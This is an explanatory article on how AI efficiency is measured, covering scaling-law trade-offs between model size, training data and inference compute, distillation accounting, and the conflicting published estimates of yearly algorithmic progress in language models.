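# Measuring AI's data efficiency, training efficiency and inference efficiency

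## Data, training and inference efficiency, and why they can move in opposite directions

AI efficiency means reaching a given level of performance with fewer resources. For language models, the kind of AI behind systems such as ChatGPT, the resources are training text, computation for training, and computation for running the trained model each time someone uses it. A developer can reduce the use of any of these by inventing a better method, or reduce the use of one by using more of another. Much of the confusion about how fast AI is becoming more efficient comes from mistaking these trade-offs for better methods.

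The best-known measurements track training computation. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the training computation needed to reach a fixed capability falls severalfold each year, though the essay describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". Researchers have far fewer measurements of how much training text models need or how efficiently they run.

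### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of one, on average about three quarters of an English word. The function contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. In pre-training, a developer does this with general text, now trillions of tokens of it. Post-training is all the training after that, such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the parameters according to how the results score.

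Pre-training performance is usually measured by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next in text it was not trained on. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.94 corresponds to guessing among about seven equally likely tokens. Most of the mathematics in this field uses loss because it is smooth and easy to measure. However, users don't pay for low loss, and two models with the same loss can score differently on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

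Computation comes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the two approximations that the field still relies on. Running a model with N parameters on one token takes about 2N operations, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward one, so a training token takes about 6N. For a model that trains on D tokens:

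Training compute ≈ 6ND

Inference compute per token ≈ 2N

These shortcuts become inaccurate in predictable cases. The fuller formula has a term for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones, and this term grows with the length of the text. In a model of standard shape that is 8,192 units wide, it equals the 2N term at around 98,000 tokens, so the shortcut understates the compute needed for very long documents and very long chains of reasoning. The definition of N also varies. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, whereas later work usually counts all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes this difference. Mixture-of-experts models route each token through only part of the network, so the N that determines their compute is the number of active parameters.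 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them per token, according to Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*.

### Three ratios at fixed performance

Measuring each kind of efficiency means comparing two ways of reaching the same performance. Training efficiency rises when reaching a given score or loss takes less training compute. Inference efficiency rises when doing a given task to a given standard takes less inference compute. Data efficiency, which many papers call sample efficiency, rises when a learning method needs fewer unique training tokens of a given kind to reach the same performance.

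If a recipe from 2022 needs 4 × 10²³ operations to reach some score and a recipe from 2024 needs 10²³, training efficiency has risen fourfold, and the newer recipe has a compute multiplier of 4. The equivalent for text is the data multiplier, the factor by which the dataset would have to grow for the older method to match the newer one. A multiplier depends on which score is chosen as the target. For example, adding more code to a corpus will cut the compute needed to pass a programming test by more than the compute needed to pass a history test.

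When people quote a trend in "compute efficiency" or "algorithmic progress", they nearly always mean the operations used in pre-training, which leaves out most of post-training and all of inference. An Epoch AI essay that lists estimates of these trends labels one study as covering pre-training only and three others as "mostly pre-training". The studies focus on pre-training because developers publish very little about the compute they use for post-training. This omission matters more now that reinforcement learning for reasoning has become central to how the leading developers improve their models. The essay treats inference efficiency as a separate matter.

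Data efficiency is a property of the training method, so better data does not improve it. Suppose a laboratory filters the spam out of its corpus, keeps the model and training procedure the same, and finds that half as many tokens now give the same score. That is a gain in data quality, because only the text has improved. To show a gain in data efficiency, the laboratory would have to hold the text fixed and change the method. Since training compute is 6ND, either change cuts the number of operations, and both are counted in the same published trend. Epoch AI's essay, drawing on arguments by Beren Millidge, suggests that most of the measured progress probably comes from better data, and that "algorithmic progress" is therefore something of a misnomer.

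A developer who makes four passes over a corpus of 1 trillion tokens trains on 4 trillion tokens. The compute estimate 6ND includes all 4 trillion, but data efficiency counts only the 1 trillion unique tokens. Repeated text is worth less than new text, and *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes one correction, which replaces D with a smaller number of "effective" tokens, assuming that the value of repeated tokens decays exponentially. Repetition still helps, so a developer who is short of text can use extra passes to get more out of it, which raises data efficiency but lowers training efficiency.

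### The Hoffmann scaling law and three models with the same loss

The swap between size, text and compute has a well-known formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

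where E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^α is the shortfall from having finitely many parameters, and B/D^β is the shortfall from having trained on finitely many tokens. Each shrinks as N or D grows, so more text can make up for fewer parameters, up to a point. In these experiments no run used up its corpus, so tokens seen and unique tokens are the same thing.

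Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D, that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. They concluded that both should be scaled at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb for a "compute-optimal" model. Chinchilla uses a quarter as much compute per token to run as Gopher, but it needed almost five times as much training text.

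For Chinchilla, the formula gives a size term of 0.0835 and a data term of 0.1632, for a loss of about 1.94. Cutting the model to 10 billion parameters raises the size term to 0.1618. Keeping the same loss then requires the data term to fall to 0.0849, which takes about 14.5 trillion tokens. The table also includes the model that reaches this loss with the least training compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute per token (FLOP) |
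|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 30 billion | 2.7 trillion | about 90 | 4.9 × 10²³ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 billion | 14.5 trillion | 1,450 | 8.7 × 10²³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

The 70-billion model needs the least text, the 30-billion model the least training compute, and the 10-billion model the least compute to run. Compared with the 70-billion model, the 10-billion model takes about ten times the data, about 1.5 times the training compute and one seventh of the inference compute per token. The architecture, learning procedure and kind of text are the same in every row, so none of these differences comes from a new invention. An analyst who mistook the largest and smallest models for successive products would report that data efficiency had fallen by a factor of ten and training efficiency by a third, while inference efficiency per token had risen sevenfold.

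This practice is called overtraining, and it makes sense for a model that will be used heavily. Here the extra training takes about 2.8 × 10²³ operations, and each token processed afterwards takes 1.2 × 10¹¹ fewer, so the 10-billion-parameter model uses less compute overall after about 2.3 trillion tokens. A service that handles 10 billion tokens a day processes that many in under eight months. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget.

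These numbers depend on fitted constants that may be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph in the Hoffmann paper. They found that the published constants fit those points badly, because the Hoffmann paper had rounded the constants too coarsely and the fitting program had stopped too early. With the unrounded constants, which survive as comments in the Hoffmann paper's source files, the 10-billion-parameter model needs about 25 trillion tokens and 2.5 times Chinchilla's training compute to match Chinchilla's loss. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, it can't match that loss with any amount of data, because its size term alone is larger than Chinchilla's size and data terms combined. A 20-billion-parameter model still can, using about 16 trillion tokens, 3.3 times Chinchilla's training compute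 and two sevenths of its inference compute.

The new fit casts more doubt on the middle row of the table. It puts the compute-optimal ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter, which Chinchilla already uses, so the training saving of the 30-billion-parameter model looks like an artefact of the original constants. Under every version of the fit, a smaller model that takes less compute to run can match a larger one if it is trained with more text and more compute. The extra amount needed is uncertain by a factor of two or more, and below a certain model size no amount of text is enough.

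Two further cautions apply to any calculation of this kind. The original experiments stopped at 500 billion tokens, and 14.5 trillion is 29 times as many. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula's constants are also specific to the text used to fit them. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used a different web corpus and had to fit its own constants, and Besiroglu and colleagues mention work in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for a higher-quality corpus. Better data can therefore change the best size for a model as well as the number of tokens it needs.

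Overtraining is now common practice. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists openly released examples, including Meta's Llama-2-7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 290 per parameter), and Google's Gemma-7B, trained on 6 trillion (about 860 per parameter). The paper describes these figures as multiples of the recommended ratio, but they are tokens per parameter, so Llama-2-7B's ratio is about 14 times the rule of thumb. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in openly released models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Ruiloba Portilla measures the same shift in terms of model size, and finds that it roughly halves every 15 months relative to the compute-optimal size.

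Both trends reflect developers choosing a different row of the table, so they are not evidence that methods are getting worse at learning from text. An estimate of training efficiency from published models will tend to understate progress in methods if it ignores this choice, because developers used part of the later models' training compute to reduce the compute needed to run them. There is a limit to how small a model can be made this way, but estimates of it differ. Ruiloba Portilla cites one that puts the smallest workable model at around 30 percent of the compute-optimal size, and another study that tested up to 10,000 tokens per parameter without finding that the loss got worse.

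### Distillation and the missing teacher

An overtrained model's own figures include all the data and compute used to train it, but a distilled model's figures may not. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. In the purest version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token that followed in the text.

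Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. By the usual convention, which counts only DistilBERT's own training, that is at least a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, and including BERT's training brings the total to at least 103 percent of BERT's compute, for a slightly weaker model that takes less compute to run.

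Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the whole bill down. With the 6ND and 2N shortcuts (they use a more exact count), it has three parts:

Total compute ≈ 6 × N(student) × D(student) + 2 × N(teacher) × D(student) + 6 × N(teacher) × D(teacher)

The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model from the table teaches a 10-billion-parameter student over 1 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 0.6 × 10²³ operations. Adding the compute used to run the teacher brings the total to 2.0 × 10²³. If the developer stores the teacher's outputs for many later students, it can be fair to count the teacher's training and leave out the compute used to run it, which gives 6.5 × 10²³.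 Counting all three terms gives 7.9 × 10²³, about thirteen times the figure for the student's training alone.

Distillation's advantage over ordinary training depends on whether the teacher's training compute counts. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, then used their fitted scaling law to compare the two methods at equal total compute. If the teacher's training counts, training the student directly always produces a better model. If the teacher already exists or will have other uses, distillation produces a better student up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size, after which ordinary training catches up. Busbridge and colleagues also confirmed the capacity gap, in which a teacher that is too strong for its student makes the student worse.

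Leaving the teacher's compute out of the student's total makes sense for a company that has already built the large model, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how quickly the whole field could reach a new level of capability. According to a note in Epoch AI's essay, distillation lets a small budget reach a level that a larger model has already reached, but it does not let the largest budget reach a higher one. Data counts can leave out the teacher too. It may have needed trillions of tokens of human text, and none of them appear in the student's total unless someone adds them.

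### Longer reasoning at the time of use

The inference compute a user's request takes is the compute per token multiplied by the number of tokens. A 10-billion-parameter model that needs ten times as many tokens as a 70-billion-parameter model to solve a problem uses about 1.4 times as much compute on it, even though it uses one-seventh as much per token. This is why the definition of inference efficiency fixes a task and a standard and lets the token count vary.

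The point became pressing in late 2024, when OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Ruiloba Portilla notes that on certain science and mathematics benchmarks, such models gained as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Recording that gain as a compute multiplier of 10 makes it look like progress in training efficiency, even though part of the cost recurs with every question. A developer can spread the one-off cost of training over all later uses, but not the cost of inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests, however, that the extra spending is unlikely to remain a burden for long for any given capability.

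The standard estimate of how much training compute extra inference can replace predates reasoning models. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied several techniques separately and estimated the following ranges, all at constant performance and relative to models of the time such as GPT-4.

| Kind of task | Inference compute | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
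| Most language tasks that do not turn on specific facts or very narrow skills | 10 to 100 times more | about 10 times less |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times more | about 100 times less |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts (some coding, formal proofs) | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more | 1,000 to 10,000 times less |
| Most tasks, trading the other way | at least about 10 times less | 10 to 100 times more |

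The underlying evidence comes from disparate sources, including agents that play the board game Hex, the pruning of image networks (removing parameters that matter little), repeated sampling on programming problems, and the Hoffmann formula. For overtraining alone, Villalobos and Atkinson found that a developer could cut inference compute about fivefold by using about sixteen times more training compute. That looks far worse than the 10-billion model above, mainly because they followed each trade until a further 1% cut in inference compute required 6% more training compute. Earlier cuts require much less extra training compute. They had no estimate for chain-of-thought reasoning, the technique that has since mattered most.

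Later estimates of this kind often repeat earlier ones. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* equates ten times more inference compute with roughly three to ten times more pre-training, but it cites Villalobos and Atkinson for this, along with the 2021 study of Hex that their analysis extended.

Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis adds new data from benchmark runs that include reasoning models. He grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best ones in each group needed to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He estimates that one order of magnitude of training trades for 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, in line with the 2023 range, but his published token counts differ by a factor of 14,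 or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are rough because the groups mix models from different dates and developers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods and data. The analysis also counts tokens rather than operations. Models with less training compute usually have fewer parameters and so use fewer operations per token, so the gap in operations is probably smaller.

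Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two models from the same release is cleaner. OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one had nine times the training compute. It scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token, while on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. There is probably no single exchange rate between training and inference, and Villalobos and Atkinson had already warned that it varies by task. More inference can also make up for less training only up to a point, since Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period he looked at.

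Overtraining a model can also work well with heavier use of it afterwards. Roberts and colleagues gave each model a fixed training budget and a fixed inference budget, and let smaller models use the inference budget for more attempts at each question. If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a weak model with many attempts can outperform a strong one with few. With an inference budget of 2 × 10⁹ operations per token, a model of 37 million parameters gets 27 attempts and a model of 901 million gets one. With the same training compute, the small overtrained model scored 57.9 percent on a test of simple arithmetic reasoning, and the larger compute-optimal model scored 18.4 percent. The small models did better on all eight tests, and still did better after fine-tuning.

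These models are tiny, all under a billion parameters, and on three of the four established benchmarks neither side scored above 2 percent before fine-tuning. The scoring also counts a question as solved if any of the attempts is right, which is only useful to somebody who can easily recognise the right one. Villalobos and Atkinson found that repeated attempts could substitute for a thousandfold increase in training compute where checking was easy, but only about a tenfold increase where it was hard.

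## Regressions across published models

Most published rates of improvement in training efficiency come from comparing models that developers have released. Analysts collect each model's estimated training compute, performance and release date, then calculate how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed performance has fallen. The method is cheap because it requires no training, and it covers models that no academic group could afford to reproduce. Its drawback is that the data don't come from a designed experiment, since developers decided what to train, how large to make it and what to disclose.

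### Two ways to get a rate

The simpler method is to pick a score, keep each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that did, and draw a line through a plot of those models' compute against their dates. If the lowest training compute used to reach that score was 10²⁴ operations in January 2023 and 10²³ in January 2025, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

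A trend line fitted to published models often rests on only a handful of them, so one unusual pair can distort it badly. In an example from Epoch AI's essay on software progress, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Methods did not improve fivefold that month, so much of the gap between the two models' compute probably reflects how much xAI chose to use.

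The other way is to fit a formula that links performance to compute and date, using all the models at once. The fitted constants give the rate, so the analyst doesn't have to pick a score. According to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), this in effect averages over many possible scores. But it needs a lot of data, which is scarce, and it assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

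### The 231-model fit

Later studies dispute *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from about 200 papers, and ran 25 evaluations themselves. They measured performance by the loss on three long-used collections of text, the Penn Treebank and two from Wikipedia. Their formula needs each model's loss, date, number of parameters and number of training tokens, which were all available for only 231 models. Because models from the same paper tend to share techniques, the main analysis kept at most three per paper, which removed about 50 more.

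Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from the Hoffmann formula and let both of its shortfall terms shrink as the years pass:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the new constants. A positive a means that a later model has a lower loss with the same number of parameters. The equation can also be written in terms of "effective parameters", N × e^((a/α)(Y − Y₀)), and "effective data", D × e^((b/β)(Y − Y₀)). If effective parameters double every two years, a 2020 model with 1 billion parameters performs as well as a 2018 model with 2 billion, other things being equal.

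The doubling time for effective parameters is (α/a) × ln 2, and for effective data it is (β/b) × ln 2. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up:

1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

For example, if effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months, so after 8 months a developer needs half as much compute to reach the same loss.

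Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared them by cross-validation, which means fitting to all the models but one, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for every model. In the version they preferred, each text collection has its own A and B, while the exponents and the rates of progress are the same for all three. Its predictions for held-out models reached an R² of about 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. Most versions leave out E, the loss of an ideal model, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. They report that leaving it out makes little difference to the doubling times.

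"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain per year that is usually quoted as "3× a year". Compounded from 2014 to 2023, this implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, though the paper cautions that its data contained no observed gain of even 10,000-fold. The compute developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period, so more of the improvement in loss came from scale than from better methods.

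There are too few data to answer finer questions. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let the rate change once, at the start of some year from 2016 to 2020, only the 2017 cutoff made a pronounced difference, and they did not take this as strong evidence of a speed-up. They also fitted only the models that do not use the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. This left about half the data and gave an estimated halving time of 8.8 months, with a 95 percent interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that methods were getting worse.

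### How the interval grew

The March 2024 version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gave a central estimate of 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has the same central estimate but a 90 percent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months.

In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho, who is also the study's first author, attributes the wider interval to updated data. The interval also appears to have widened because it covers more formulas. The earlier interval matches the uncertainty of the preferred formula alone (4.5 to 14.3 months), whereas the later one matches the spread over all the formulas compared (1.7 to 22.5 months). The first version had already found a spread of 1.5 to 17.6 months across its ten best formulas, but did not include it in the headline result. Between the versions, the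 preferred formula's estimate also moved from 8.4 months (about 2.7× a year) to 6.1 months (about 3.9× a year).

The 2026 essay gives a range of "1.5× to 64×" a year. This is the same interval of 2 to 22 months in different units, since 2^(12/22) is about 1.5 and 2^(12/2) is 64. It is labeled a 95 percent interval in the essay but a 90 percent interval in the paper. The range is so wide that, over five years, the low end compounds to a factor of about 8 and the high end to about a billion. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues see reason to doubt the high end.

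### Why the fit does not measure data efficiency

The formula has a separate rate for data, so it seems to offer a yearly figure for data efficiency, which is missing elsewhere. The first version also has a table that divides the progress between pairs of well-known models into four parts: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. The division uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, the table attributes 16.8 percent of the progress to better use of data and 2.1 percent to better use of parameters. In all twelve pairs, the share for better use of data is between six and a half and eight times the share for better use of parameters.

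All twelve rows come from one fitted formula, so they would agree with each other even if the formula were wrong. Ho says in a note to the Epoch AI essay that he considers the split very weak evidence. Its confidence intervals are extremely wide, and after small changes to the numerical search for the best-fitting constants, the fit sometimes attributed most of the improvement to parameters instead. The total for compute was much more stable.

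Under the formula, the total can be stable while the split between parameters and data isn't. Compute has a doubling time of 8 months if the doubling time is 24 months for parameters and 12 for data, or the reverse. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need many large models trained on little text and many small models trained on a lot, from every period. But later models usually had more parameters, more text and better methods all at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues list the simultaneous arrival of scaling and better methods among their limitations, because it also makes the total harder to estimate.

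Even a precise split would not give data efficiency, because the fit counts both a cleaner corpus and a better learning method as an increase in effective data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues say their approach can't separate the two. To separate them, researchers have to retrain models with the method or the data held fixed.

### Later estimates, from 3× to 60× a year

Loss on Wikipedia text doesn't directly measure how well models do what people now want from them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore used 1,324 published scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50 percent when the two are equal. Because many models were scored on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can link an old, easy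 benchmark to a new, hard one even when no single model has an informative score on both.

To get from capability to efficiency they used the relation

C = k × ln(F) + q

where C is the capability score, F is training compute and q is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k within families of models that a developer trained in several sizes with one recipe, so that compute was the main thing that differed. This deals with the problem that scale and methods usually improve together. The average k was 0.168, and among leading models q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score then falls by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

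The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve Meta models in three families. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 imply 4× to 5× a year, and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20×. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. The paper's text gives a range of 1× to 50×, and the 2026 essay gives 2× to 50×. An alternative regression in the same work gave 20× a year (7× to 40×), and a direct search for newer models that matched older ones with less compute gave about 10×, with individual cases from 2× to 400×.

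Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured performance by time horizon, the length, in human working time, of tasks that a system completes half the time. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, mostly inferring horizons from benchmark scores, and found a roughly straight line between the logarithms of compute and horizon. Dividing the growth rate of horizons by the slope of that line gives the growth of effective compute. Subtracting the growth of actual compute leaves the part due to better methods and data, which they estimated at about 3.5× a year. The 2026 essay lists this estimate as 3×, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

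They also noticed a problem with using model families this way. Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same corpus, so the larger models had more parameters but no more text. Using extra compute only for parameters raises performance less than dividing it between parameters and text. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, according to the Hoffmann formula, the R² of their fit rose from 0.906 to 0.949. A slope from such a family probably understates the effect of compute on performance. In the calculation by Ho, Denain and colleagues, that would make progress in methods look faster than it was.

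The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average across levels, using weights he chose, gave a factor of about 60, and one level gave 30,000. After also considering other work, Scher settled on 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

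Scher's figure measures catching up, or how quickly someone can repeat a result that a larger training run has already achieved. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because distillation helps followers and a score is easier to reach once somebody has shown that it can be reached. But distillation may not explain much of the gap between the studies. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify, and including them changed the estimate from 6× to about 5×. Scher's later models are also more often reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on inference compute that the method leaves out.

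In his February 2026 essay, Ho's own best guess for all of training, including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. He added that he might give a different figure on another day.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Fall in training compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on three text collections | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
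| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | 3× to 3.5× | 2× to 40× |
| Scher, for MIRI, 2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 16× to 60× (overall guess 20×) | 2× to 200× |
| Ho, for Epoch AI, 2026 | Personal judgement on all of training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The intervals represent different kinds of uncertainty. The interval for Ho, Denain and colleagues mostly reflects differences between the estimates from three families of models, and the last two intervals are personal judgements.

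Ho argues that several approaches all point to rapid progress and that this is unlikely to be a coincidence. He seems right about the direction, but the estimates share people and data. Ho led two of the studies and made the final judgement himself, Scher's compute figures come from the institute where Ho works, and both Ho's 2025 paper and Whitfill's take a slope from the Llama 3.1 family. The only figure from inside a leading laboratory comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes as guessing about 4× a year in 2025. No one can check that figure unless he publishes the data behind it. Together, this evidence supports little more precision than a several-fold improvement each year.

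### Whitfill's objection

The 2024 formula makes the quality of methods depend only on the date, which, taken literally, means that every laboratory and university has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is false and that the differences do more than add noise. Developers test their methods on small runs before deciding how much data and compute to use on a large one, so their choice of scale depends on the quality of their methods, which the analyst cannot observe.

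The bias can go either way. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the regression credits data with gains that came partly from methods, and it underestimates progress over time. The opposite can happen if a laboratory with excellent methods can release the leading model using a modest dataset and has no reason to go further, while a weaker rival compensates with scale. The regression then underestimates how much data helps and attributes too much of the improvement to time.

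Whitfill ran simulations using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true growth of effective data at 45 percent a year and varied the correlation between a laboratory's unobserved quality and its choice of dataset size. With a correlation of 0.5, the regression estimated growth of 16.5 percent a year on average, and with −0.5 it estimated 93 percent. He warns that the size of these errors depends on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

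He also suggests a rough check. In controlled experiments with fixed methods, the exponent β for data is about 0.37, but the 2024 regression found about 0.04. The rate of progress for data is b/β, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Dividing this exponential rate by nine would turn a yearly tripling into growth of about 13 percent a year.

Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", but the ninefold figure is probably too pessimistic. Whitfill says the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection, and one is that the formulas differ. The experimental exponent describes how fast loss falls towards the floor E, and most of the 2024 fits have no floor. Fitting the same data without a floor produces a smaller exponent, because most of the loss can't be removed by adding text. It should also produce a smaller b, in which case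 much of the error cancels in the ratio. This would fit the report by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that including E barely changed their doubling times.

None of this justifies the assumption that laboratories are equally good, and Whitfill's point applies to almost any estimate from released models. He proposes running experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the method themselves. He also suggests finding an outside event, such as a chip shortage, that changed how much compute a laboratory used without changing the quality of its methods.

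### Missing compute, missing tokens and missing post-training

Better data would improve these regressions more than better statistics would. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could use only about 60 percent of the models they had collected, even though papers in that period still commonly reported parameter and token counts. Leading developers now often publish neither. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but larger runs may well have happened since without a public estimate. Epoch's dashboard, *Trends in AI*, lists software efficiency as one of the drivers of progress but gives no yearly rate for it, although it does for training compute (5×) and chip performance per dollar (1.49×).

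The gap is larger for data efficiency. An analyst can sometimes guess compute from the number of chips and the length of a training run, but cannot tell from those figures how many tokens the model saw, let alone how many were unique.

Performance is hard to track over long periods too. Most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, after which a much better model scores about the same as a slightly better one. Putting many benchmarks on one scale, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did, solves this only where enough models have scores on both old and new benchmarks. Developers also train with well-known benchmarks in mind, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. Ho thinks this should make people slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, though he can't say how much more.

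The most serious gap is post-training. The 2024 study excludes it by design. The later studies rate finished models, so their scores include any gains from post-training, but their compute figures still cover mostly pre-training. A laboratory that moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning can therefore seem to have become more efficient when it has only moved the compute to a stage that analysts don't see. According to a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI made such a shift with GPT-5, which used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

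The essay's table of estimates has three entries for post-training, but none establishes a yearly trend. A rough 2023 calculation by Davidson and colleagues found most individual techniques equivalent to using 5 to 30 times more training compute. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10 times on tests such as GPQA and MATH. Both are one-off gains. The only yearly rate is 3×, which Anthropic's safety policy labels an informal estimate and doesn't explain.

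### Two single comparisons

With so little data, a close comparison of two models can be as informative as a regression. Epoch AI's essay looks at GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 after using about the same training compute. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The essay extrapolates from how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match it. The result is a training efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to a factor of about 30 to 3,000 over five years.

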